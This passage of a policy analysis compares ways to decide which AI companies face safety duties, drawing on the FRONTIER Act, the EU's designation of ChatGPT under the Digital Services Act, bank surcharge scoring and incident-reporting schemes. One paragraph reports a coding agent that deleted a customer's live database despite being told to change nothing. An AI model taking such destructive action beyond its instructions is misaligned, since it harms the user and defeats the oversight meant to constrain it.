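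The bill is weaker against dangerous systems that cost little to build. The official in charge could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If training becomes more efficient, a laboratory could build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could extend the bill's duties to it. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk, though they could still regulate how people use AI. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress begins in January 2027.

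If a law applies only to companies above both a compute threshold and a spending threshold, a company can avoid it by staying below either one. A company has to stay below both if crossing either threshold is enough to trigger the law. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute for this reason, and because each can serve as a check if the figures for the other are wrong. The FRONTIER Act joins its triggers with "and", which spares more small firms but leaves more gaps.

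Toner and Fist describe another choice. A law can start with a narrow definition and add cases, or start with a broad one and exempt companies that can show they behave responsibly. The broad definition puts the work of proving safety on companies, which know their products best, but many of them would have nothing dangerous to report.

The large number of harmless companies is a strong reason to filter companies before assessing their risk. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 AI companies pose a systemic risk, and that an assessment identifies 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Assessing all 10,000 would flag 18 dangerous companies and 499 harmless ones. If a filter based on reach, incidents and open release first selected 300 companies, including 18 of the 20 dangerous ones, the assessment would flag about 16 dangerous companies and 14 harmless ones. Filtering first would therefore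 miss about two more dangerous companies but prevent about 485 false alarms. A filter based only on spending might do far worse if several of the dangerous companies have small budgets.

The simplest hybrid is a list of names, such as the six signatories of the White House accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have a committee of independent board members oversee this. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the companies have set dates in January for board reviews. Who has these duties depends purely on the company, while what the duties require largely follows risk. Nobody has to measure anything to know which companies are covered, but the list does not grow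 when a new laboratory catches up.

### Four organisations under four triggers

The differences are easier to see with four invented organisations:

- **A frontier developer** spends $20 billion a year on AI and trained its latest model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- **A low-budget laboratory** spends $150 million a year. It has published an open model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, that hacks nearly as well as the best closed models of six months ago.
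- **A companion app** has 20 million users and runs on another company's model. It spends $40 million a year on AI and trains nothing.
- **A bank** with revenue of $30 billion has fine-tuned an open model, using 10^20 FLOP, to recommend which loans to approve. It spends $200 million a year on AI, mostly to detect fraud.

| Organisation | Company: $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI | Model: more than 10^25 FLOP | Use: a list of decisions about credit, jobs and health | Risk: dangerous capabilities or effects across society |
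|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Covered | Covered | Missed, unless it sells a product for a listed use | Covered |
| Low-budget laboratory | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered, if somebody tests the model |
| Companion app | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered, if somebody studies its effects |
| Bank | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered, unless many banks share the model |

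The company trigger covers the developer that most needs monitoring and covers no company unnecessarily, but it misses the laboratory and the app. Other versions of the trigger do worse. A threshold of $500 million in total revenue would cover the bank but still miss the laboratory and the app. A threshold of $100 million in AI spending would cover the laboratory, and also the bank if its spending on fraud detection counted, but not the app.

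The model trigger gives the same results as the company trigger. Lowering its threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover the laboratory, along with many much less capable models. No compute threshold, however low, would cover the app.

A trigger based on use covers only the bank. Rules against unfair lending are a good reason to check the bank's model, but flagging it as a systemic risk is mostly a false alarm, because its errors usually affect only its own applicants and financial supervisors already watch it. Lawmakers could add companionship to the list of covered uses, but the rule would then apply equally to an app with 2,000 users.

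The risk trigger gives the best results in the table, but only on the assumption that someone has measured the risk. The laboratory has little reason to test how well its model can hack. The app's managers may know exactly how many users they have but never ask what would happen to crisis lines if the service changed suddenly.

Imposing duties when any one of several triggers is met would work better than relying on a single trigger. High spending would bring in a developer, and a large number of users would bring in an app. If anyone can download a laboratory's model weights, a public institute could test the model without the laboratory's cooperation, and the regulator could then designate the laboratory. A bank would have only its existing duties unless reports from several banks showed that they all relied on the same model.

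Each company's duties could then match the danger it poses. The developer would need company-wide controls, including protection against theft and sabotage. The app's provider would need to watch for dependence among users and for the effects of sudden changes. Designating the laboratory would come too late for the model it has already published, so the regulator could only require the laboratory to test its next model before release.

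## How do rules that tighten with size and reach work in practice?

Regulators of online platforms, banks and insurers already impose heavier duties on companies as they grow. Their experience is some of the best evidence on how rules triggered by reach would work for AI. One of these regulatory regimes now covers ChatGPT.

### Forty-five million users

Once an online service reaches the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million average monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission designates it as a "very large" platform or search engine. The provider must then assess the service's systemic risks every year and, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, before introducing a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, pay for a yearly independent audit and give vetted researchers access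 to data.

Users can be hard to count. On the European Commission's list of designated services, the fashion retailer Zalando reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business but only 26.8 million for content from other sellers. Zalando argued that only the smaller group counted, but the EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which customers had seen other sellers' goods. Most figures on the list come from the companies themselves.

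A regulator can count users without first agreeing on what harm a service does, but the count is a poor measure of how severe that harm is. Wikipedia has 151.1 million users and Temu, an online marketplace that sells goods such as chargers and baby toys, has 75 million, so by this measure Wikipedia needs at least as much oversight as Temu. A service with 44 million users has none of the extra duties, however dangerous it is.

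### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated in any category under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that this number covers only the search function and leaves out people who just chat.

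The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns results in any format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) explain in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT fits this definition because it can search the web and combine what it finds into one answer, and because "any format" includes prose as well as a list of links. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. The European Commission gives much the same reason in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, and calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

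Lorente and Gardhouse wanted the Commission to also treat ChatGPT as partly a platform, because users can build customised versions of it. But Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, notes that the platform label would have given OpenAI protection from liability.

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messages, and it could separate ChatGPT's search from its chat function in the same way. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess anyway. The Commission says it can investigate related systems, but it had not published the text of its decision by early November. If the duties cover only search, they could miss users who become emotionally dependent on the chatbot without ever asking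 it to search the web.

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, which the Commission gives as "by January 2027". (The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* gives the end of November, but that is only three months after the designation.)

The process has been slow compared with ChatGPT's growth. ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the six months to September 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold. Over the next six months the average rose by 38.7 million, nearly as much as the threshold itself. When the duties take effect, ChatGPT will have been far above the threshold for at least 15 months. Part of the delay came from doubt about ChatGPT's legal category, and that part should be shorter for the next chatbot that searches the web. A companion app that neither searches the web nor publishes users' content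 might fit neither legal category, and then these duties would not apply to it however many users it had.

### What yearly assessments have achieved

Platforms have been writing these assessments since 2023, and independent reviewers are mostly disappointed. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the civil society organisation ECNL, examines three rounds of assessments from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Each report is over 100 pages long. The later ones were easier to read, but ECNL found no meaningful improvement in their content. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without showing how it reached that rating. X sorted its risks into three tiers but did not publish the criteria.

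The reports also left obvious questions unanswered. TikTok says its automated moderation is more than 98% accurate, yet in the first half of 2025 it restored about 43% of the items whose removal users appealed. Both figures could be true, because people are more likely to appeal against bad decisions. For example, if 2 in every 100 removals are wrong, and users appeal against half of the wrong removals but only 1.35% of the correct ones, about 43% of appeals would succeed. TikTok may have such an explanation, but ECNL did not find one in the company's risk assessment.

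ECNL campaigns for stronger protection of rights and looked mainly at the parts of the reports that cover them. But the EPD, a network that supports democracy, and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe came to a similar conclusion about elections. They compared the first two sets of reports and found that platforms still mostly blamed outsiders for the risks and gave little thought to their own design.

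The enforcement record is more mixed. According to the German newspaper article inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach by early December 2026 but had fined only three companies. The most relevant fine here is the €200 million one that Temu received in May for a poor risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. When testers working for the Commission bought products on Temu, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. In July, the Commission fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million. Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026) links the failures in its assessment to staffing levels, its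 recommendation and advertising systems, and the way it measured risk.

These cases take a long time. Temu was fined two years after its designation (PPC Land, 2026). It objected that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). An AI company could have a stronger case for this objection, since it may have replaced its model several times in two years.

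A second case against Temu is directly about growth. In November 2026, the Commission provisionally found that Temu had not increased its inspections or human moderators in line with the number of products on sale, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). This comes close to a legal duty to expand safeguards as a product grows. The Commission did not need a formula for this because the Act already requires effective measures against known risks.

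The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta, published on 3 December, suggest that a company can repeat an assessment without becoming safer. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments of Facebook and Instagram, and that the risk stayed largely the same. Meta rejects the findings and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That figure does not show how many scams remained. The assessments were still useful to the Commission as written proof that Meta knew about the problem.

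Under the Act, a European board of national regulators also publishes a yearly overview of systemic risks, which combines evidence from companies' assessments, audits and outside research. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the board needs to examine the companies' assessments more critically. So far, then, the assessments have worked better as source material for a regulator that does its own tests than as a way to make companies investigate themselves.

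### Ten thousand business users

The AI Act also takes account of reach, but only for models. Annex XIII lists seven criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model that has not met the compute threshold. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission presumes once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

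Ten thousand businesses is a low threshold, about one in 3,000 of the more than 30 million in the EU, whereas the Digital Services Act requires a tenth of the population. But the presumption is also weak, because it establishes only that a model has high impact. To find that the model poses a systemic risk, the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria, such as its size, training data and test results, and conclude that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

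Lawyers could disagree about whether reach alone is enough to classify a model as presenting systemic risk. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the Act's binding definition ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider designated only for its number of customers would probably use that definition to challenge the Commission's decision.

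There seems to be no public example of such a designation. One likely reason is that the developers with the most business customers also train very large models, which the compute threshold already covers. The criterion would matter more for a small, cheap model that thousands of companies had built into their products.

A rule that counts registered customers would be hard to apply to a developer that sells its model through a cloud company. The cloud company may be the developer's only registered customer, even if thousands of businesses use the model through it. The developer of an open-weight model may have no register at all. In any case, designation would bring no new duties for the companies that built products on the model.

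### How regulators score the largest banks

Bank regulators combine several measures of importance. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, designed a score for the world's largest banks. The committee divides each bank's figure on an indicator by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies the result by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points for that indicator. The score is the average of five equally weighted categories, most of which contain several indicators.

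The following bank is invented:

| Category | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, roughly what the bank owns plus what it has promised to lend | 370 |
| Interconnection | Lending to and borrowing from other financial institutions, and securities the bank has issued | 325 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of clients' assets, and help with issuing and trading securities | 480 |
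| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts in other countries | 200 |

The categories add up to 1,675, so the bank's score is 335. A surcharge starts at 130 points and rises in steps:

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1% |
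| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

With 335 points, the bank needs extra capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less. If that total is €800 billion, the bank must fund €16 billion more of its business with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses.

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to the financial system. Other rules and inspections deal with how likely the failure is. AI regulators could divide the work in the same way, using a product's reach and how much others depend on it to decide how closely to watch it, and using tests to measure how often it fails.

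Scoring by share would be harder to copy. If every bank doubled in size, all the scores would stay the same. That may be tolerable in a mature industry, but the total use of AI can multiply within a few years, and a relative score would not reflect that growth at all. American regulators calculate a second score on a fixed scale, and each bank gets the higher of the two surcharges.

The banking timetable is also slow. The list of global banks published in November 2025 used data from the end of 2024, and its surcharges apply from January 2027. Banks change slowly enough for this to work fairly well, but the number of European users of ChatGPT's search function grew by nearly a third from one half-year to the next.

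### Shrinking for the reporting date

Under the basic rules, most of the figures in the score are measured on a single day, the last of the bank's financial year. This gives banks a reason to look smaller on that day. If the invented bank's score fell by only six points, from 335 to 329, its surcharge would drop from 2% to 1.5%, and it would need €4 billion less in extra capital.

Suppose derivatives are one of three equally weighted indicators in the complexity category, and the bank has 400 points on this indicator. If it cuts its derivatives by 22.5% in late December, the indicator falls by about 90 points, the category by 30 and the whole score by 6. It can build its derivatives up again in January.

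Real banks do something similar. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow, 2022) found that systemically important banks, especially those with more to gain, reduced a range of the activities counted in the score at the end of the year. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), writing for the Federal Reserve, found that the largest American banks lowered their surcharges mainly by cutting derivatives in the fourth quarter. Banks have other reasons to shrink in December, including some taxes and fees, so the score may not explain all of the decline.

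The example also shows why a score with several indicators is harder to manipulate than a score with one. If the surcharge depended only on derivatives, cutting them by 22.5% would lower the bank's score by 22.5%. With five categories, the same cut lowers the score by less than 2%. That is still enough to bring a bank just above a threshold below it, so a rule with many indicators can still give banks a reason to game it if the surcharge jumps sharply at each threshold.

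Regulators have proposed two remedies. In 2024, the Basel Committee suggested that banks report averages over the year. If the invented bank kept its derivatives low for only the last two weeks, its average score would fall by about 0.2 points instead of 6. In 2023, the Federal Reserve also proposed averages, and surcharge steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. If the surcharge rose smoothly by 0.5 percentage points per 100 points of score, losing six points would save the invented bank €240 million instead of €4 billion.

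The Digital Services Act already uses six-month averages. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires a full year below 45 million users before the Commission ends a designation. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a live-streaming site, in May 2025, and the extra duties stopped four months later. Under these rules, a company could not escape by suppressing its numbers for a few weeks, but it might still stay just below the threshold for years, or count its users in a way that keeps it there. The list of designated services doesn't show how often this happens, because services that were never designated aren't on it.

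### Designating firms or regulating activities

The United States has argued since the financial crisis about how to treat large financial companies that are not banks. A law of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a company whose distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability, and the Federal Reserve then supervises it. The alternative is to regulate a risky activity wherever it takes place, without singling out any company. (The wider arguments for company-based rules appear in the previous section.)

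Under its 2012 guidance, the council first looked for companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as those for debt or derivatives, and then studied each one individually. It designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

MetLife sued, and a federal judge overturned its designation in March 2016. She found that the council had gone against its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into serious trouble. She also found that it had assumed MetLife's failure would cause other firms large losses without properly estimating them, and had ignored what the designation would cost MetLife. The council appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018.

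By then the council was lifting the other designations too. It released GE Capital in 2016 because the company had sold so much of its business, then AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. GE Capital's case is the most encouraging for supporters of designation because the company really did become smaller and less dependent on short-term borrowing, unlike a bank that trims its derivatives for a few weeks. But its parent company had other reasons to leave lending, so designation was probably not the only cause.

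The council's policy has since changed with the government:

- **2019:** New guidance told the council to try activity-based rules first. It could designate a company only if these were not enough, and it had to assess the likelihood of distress and show that the benefits justified the costs.
- **2023:** Under President Biden, the council removed these conditions. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had said that a designation under the 2019 process could take six years.
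- **2025:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the council would give more weight to economic growth and to rules that hold it back. He also planned a working group on AI in finance.

Supporters of the 2019 approach can argue that it treats competitors equally, whereas designating one company may move a dangerous activity to another. The case for designation is that some dangers come from the combination of activities inside one company, and that regulators may lack the power to regulate every activity. Both arguments apply to AI. A rule that every companion app must respond safely to users in crisis would work for apps of any size, but it would not address the effect on crisis lines when an app with 50 million users changes overnight.

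The American experience also shows the risk of relying on discretion, since the council's power to designate firms depended on evidence that could survive in court and a government willing to use that power. AI regulators would find such evidence harder to produce, because MetLife had decades of accounts and known creditors, while nobody has comparable records of how many businesses would stop working if a particular AI product failed.

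### Designing a scale for AI products

An AI rule could copy some features of the four regimes. A regulator could use average monthly users and customers to decide which companies must report, because these numbers are easy to collect and hard to hide for long. It could then add a few measures of dependence and severity, such as how many customers have no fallback, what decisions the product makes without human review, and which other systems it can act on.

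The clinic assistant shows why the extra measures matter. If it served 5,000 clinics with 3,000 patients each, 15 million people would depend on it to some degree. That is a third of the Digital Services Act's threshold, and the patients might not count as users, since the clinics are the customers. But if most of the clinics had dismissed the staff who used to sort messages, a two-day failure could do more harm than one at a much larger entertainment app.

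Combining the measures into one score would be harder than in banking. Nearly all of a bank's indicators are amounts of money, which regulators can add up across banks. A million lonely teenagers and a thousand clinics without a fallback have no obvious common unit. Somebody would have to choose the weights for a formula, and companies would argue over them. The regulator could avoid some of this by using separate triggers, as the previous section suggested.

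Duties could also rise in small steps. A company might report its suppliers and customers at 100,000 users, run standard tests at a million and submit to outside audits at ten million. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has shown where the steps should be. Small steps would give companies less reason to stay just below a threshold, but they would cover many more firms than a single high threshold would.

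A yearly report would not be enough for a product that can double its users in a few months. The regulator could also require a new assessment after changes such as the new model or the doubling of users in the companion app example. The Digital Services Act already does something similar by requiring companies to assess important new functions before release, although it lets them judge which functions are important.

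Some measures would also do less harm than others if companies gamed them. A company can lower its user count by changing how it counts, which helps nobody. But if its duties depend partly on how many customers have no fallback, the easiest way to reduce those duties may be to provide fallbacks, as long as the regulator checks that they work.

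## Who should do the monitoring, and what would it cost?

The main practical objection to monitoring every AI company is that there are too many and many are small. The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues alone contains about 9,700 organisations. Williams and colleagues point out that those who modify models include lone programmers, academics and start-ups as well as multinationals, so no single set of duties would suit them all. A regulator with a fixed number of inspectors would also have less time for each firm as it monitored more of them.

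Expertise is limited too. Developers of the most capable models have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Williams and colleagues warn that if thousands of firms had to write them, there might be too few experts, and regulators might check each one less thoroughly.

This is a convincing objection to giving every firm the duties of a frontier developer. It is less convincing against small duties, or against giving some of the work to organisations that can do it for many firms at once.

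### Three policies for modified models

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the risks that companies create when they modify someone else's model. One is for a government to regulate these companies directly, by making them register, update the model's documentation, test the modified version or report incidents. The regulator could then act against a firm that had made a model more dangerous, without waiting for the model's developer to do so. US and European aviation law works like this. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft needs an extra certificate, and to get it the company must show that the whole aircraft is still safe. Minor changes get less scrutiny.

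The weakness of direct regulation is that it burdens firms, especially small ones, for which compliance tends to cost proportionally more. Some might leave the market and others might ignore the rules. Some firms would also struggle to comply because they reach a model only through its developer's service and may be unable to see or fix the problems they cause.

A government could instead make model developers limit what their customers can do. Developers would have to test likely modifications before release, check who their customers are, watch for fine-tuning on dangerous data, or leave a safety margin for later improvements. EU law similarly requires companies that sell ingredients for explosives to verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small, and several developers already take some of these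 measures.

But a developer cannot foresee every modification, and many of the controls are impractical for open models. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rule forbids the parent company to do. Williams and colleagues also worry that developers might ban useful modifications to protect themselves, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove their monitoring.

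The remaining option is to rely on liability law and voluntary guidance, with no new regulation. Liability law lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness, and it can cover dangers that no legislator foresaw. But it works only after the harm, and victims may be unable to prove carelessness when the developer has most of the evidence. It also works poorly when harm is spread thinly, since few people would sue ten employers over ten rejected job applications. Guidance is cheap and lets a government test requirements before making them compulsory, but many small firms may never follow it.

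Williams and colleagues recommend a sequence. Governments should publish guidance now. When they regulate model developers, they should make them take likely modifications into account. They should regulate downstream developers only if enough harm still comes from modified models, and then only some of them. Three questions would decide which:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model?
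2. Has the firm intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way?
3. Does the firm have other reasons to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk? Examples are a warning from the original developer, much better results on tasks in dangerous fields, or heavy use of compute.

If the answer to the first question and to at least one of the others was yes, a firm would have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the increase. For compute, Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a limit as high as 10% of the threshold for regulated models. In the EU that would be 10^24 FLOP, about 17,000 times the compute used by the maker of the clinic assistant in the earlier example.

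The clinic assistant would probably escape all duties under this test. If it ran on an older model, the first question would exclude it. If it ran on a frontier model, fine-tuning on patients' messages might weaken the safeguards without the firm's knowledge, and the second question covers only changes the firm knows about. None of the questions concerns how many clinics depend on the product. Williams and colleagues designed the test to find companies that make a regulated model more dangerous, and it is a sensible way to do that, but it would miss risks that come from shared suppliers or from the number of users.

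Williams and colleagues want governments to investigate whether harms come from modified models, but they found few verified cases. Without records of which product uses which model, proof will stay hard to find, and a lack of cases will mean little. Basic record-keeping therefore has to come before any decision about heavier duties. Williams and colleagues partly acknowledge this by listing a better understanding of the sector among the benefits of light duties such as registration.

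### Dividing the work

No organisation in the supply chain sees everything, so it makes sense to give each one the part of the monitoring that it can do best:

| Organisation | What it sees best | Monitoring it could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves for all customers of its own service | Test likely modifications, look for misuse across accounts, warn customers about faults and updates | What happens after an answer leaves its service, and all use of open copies |
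| Cloud company | Accounts, computing load and outages | Report how many customers depend on each model | Whether the answers are right |
| Product builder | Instructions, tools, permissions and users | Limit what the product may do, retest it after changes, count faults | Faults in other firms' products |
| Deployer | Whether a result was right and whom it harmed | Record errors and near misses, tell the builder, keep a fallback | The cause of the error |
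| Public body | Reports from all the others | Compare reports, find common causes, warn everyone affected | Whatever nobody reports |

The parts work together only if somebody can trace a fault in a product to the model inside it. Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from EU food law, which requires every business to know who supplied an ingredient and which businesses bought the result. If a clinic reported a missed heart attack, the public body could trace the fault from the assistant to a particular version of a model, and then to every other product that used that version.

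Medicines regulators use a simple measure called the proportional reporting ratio to find patterns in such reports. Suppose the public body has 200 reports about products that use one model version, and 20 of them (10%) concern missed heart attacks. Of 4,800 reports about all other medical products, 48 (1%) concern missed heart attacks. The ratio is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

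The method does not require anyone to know how many queries each product handled. It also works when most faults go unreported, as long as people report all kinds of fault equally often. If they report only one in ten of each kind, both percentages stay the same. But a news story about one model could prompt many reports about it and raise the ratio even if its faults had not changed. The method also cannot detect an error that all models share, because that raises both percentages together. To find shared errors, the public body would need the tests with invented cases described earlier.

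Firms may not report faults if they expect to be fined for doing so. To avoid this problem, American aviation has since the 1970s let pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A public body that collects reports about AI could be separate from the enforcement authority in the same way, although leniency would have to exclude deliberate or criminal conduct.

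### Safety staff in every organisation

Some people who work in AI safety and security argue that every organisation that uses AI needs somebody with expertise in AI safety, even a bank or hospital that trains no models. They think a developer cannot finish the safety work before release, because safety depends as much on where a model is used as on the model itself.

The argument draws on three older ideas. The engineer Nancy Leveson showed that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between working parts, and these interactions appear fully only when the system is running. Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards the limits of safe practice, usually without anyone deciding to. Outsiders can hardly see this drift. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi found in 2015 that a densely connected financial network can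 absorb small shocks but spread large ones, so watching a single institution is not enough.

If monitoring requirements were scaled to the number of people affected, an organisation whose AI affects fewer than 1,000 people a week would need only someone responsible for it part-time, with the power to halt it. Above that, the organisation would need a dedicated team. Above a million people a week, it would need separate staff to run the system, check it and audit the checks.

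An accident in July 2025 shows the strengths and weaknesses of the idea. A coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. A person with safety training might have warned him that he needed a technical barrier rather than a written instruction. But Replit made the more lasting repair when it began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. This also protected its other customers, whether or not they employed anyone who understood the danger.

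The best objection to the proposal is that suppliers can make the repairs. If each of 5,000 clinics employed a half-time specialist, a single product would occupy the equivalent of 2,500 full-time experts. Ten good specialists at the firm that makes the assistant could probably prevent more harm. The argument from networks doesn't support the proposal much either, because a safety officer in one clinic sees only that clinic. It better supports creating a public body that pools reports.

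Supporters of local staff concede that some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, need controls at the model developer because no user could undo the damage. Their case is most convincing for hospitals, banks and utilities, where local staff can notice drift and a failure could hurt many people. For the smallest organisations, the scaled proposal means naming one responsible person, which is cheap and hard to object to.

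### What banks, airlines and drug companies have to do

Supporters of local safety staff point out that in older industries, organisations that use a technology have to do safety work, as well as its makers. Their usual example from banking is SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It told banks to manage the risk that their statistical models were wrong, including models bought from vendors, though small banks could use simpler controls.

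This example has become weaker because the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks generally rely on their own controls, unless they have many complex models or unusual activities. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, and supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists all of these among the main changes.

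The smallest banks therefore have almost no specific duties under the guidance, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. Even the old version did not require small local banks to validate their models every year, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes. In October 2025 the OCC told these banks to match their practices to their own risks and use of models, according to RegReport's *OCC addresses exam procedures for community banks* (2025).

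Two features of the new guidance would still be useful for AI companies. A bank that treats a model as immaterial may only need to list it, watch its performance and notice if it becomes more important. Banks should also consider whether several of their models depend on the same data or assumptions. This is the same problem as shared suppliers, although each bank looks only at its own models.

Bank supervisors are also examining newer AI. A source told *Reuters* that AI now comes up in every US bank examination, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, examiners were asking how banks limit, audit and shut down AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). In November the OCC gave its examiners a 16-component framework for generative and agentic AI that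 covers oversight of vendors' agents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

There is little evidence on how well SR 11-7 worked. The agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback as reasons for revising it, but they do not estimate the losses that the old guidance prevented. It did not prevent all losses involving faulty models. In early 2012, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new risk model that roughly halved the reported risk of a trading portfolio. The model contained errors, and the portfolio later lost about $6 billion.

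Aviation rules require more of small operators. Airlines must have a safety management system, which is a set of routines for finding hazards, assessing and reducing the risks, and checking that the measures work. In 2024 the US regulator extended this requirement to charter and air tour companies, which have until May 2027 to comply. A pilot who runs such a business alone does not need the parts that involve other staff, such as an employee reporting system, but must still look for hazards and keep records.

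The evidence for these systems is encouraging but thin. A 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that some studies linked them with fewer accidents, but few of the studies were of high quality, and the review could not determine which parts of a system mattered most. American airlines had become much safer before the duty applied to them. An alliance of airlines, manufacturers and government agencies that shares data on hazards reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Much else changed in those years, so the figure is only weak evidence for sharing data, but it is at least as good as the evidence for making each company write its own plan.

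Rules on reporting drug side effects require the least from those at the end of the supply chain. In the United States, the company that holds a drug's approval must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days. A company that only packages or distributes the drug can pass reports on to the approval holder within five days, and doctors need not report at all. An AI law could copy the rule for distributors by letting a small firm forward a report to its supplier when it cannot tell whether a fault comes from its own product or from the model.

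Side-effect reporting has the best evidence of the three systems, though it is mixed. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The reports that do arrive are still valuable. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied 462 medicines withdrawn because of side effects, and in 72% of cases the evidence consisted of individual reports. However, the first withdrawal came a median of six years after the first report. Pooled reports of AI incidents could probably also reveal dangers that tests had missed, but a six-year delay would be far too long for products that change every few months.

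### The cost of a duty on nearly everyone

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the best available evidence of what happens when a digital rule covers almost every company. Since May 2018 it has applied to most organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU, whatever their size.

Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of apps to leave the store, and that new app releases fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated, using a model of demand and entry, that the law would reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will be good, so when fewer apps appear, some future successes are lost along with the failures.

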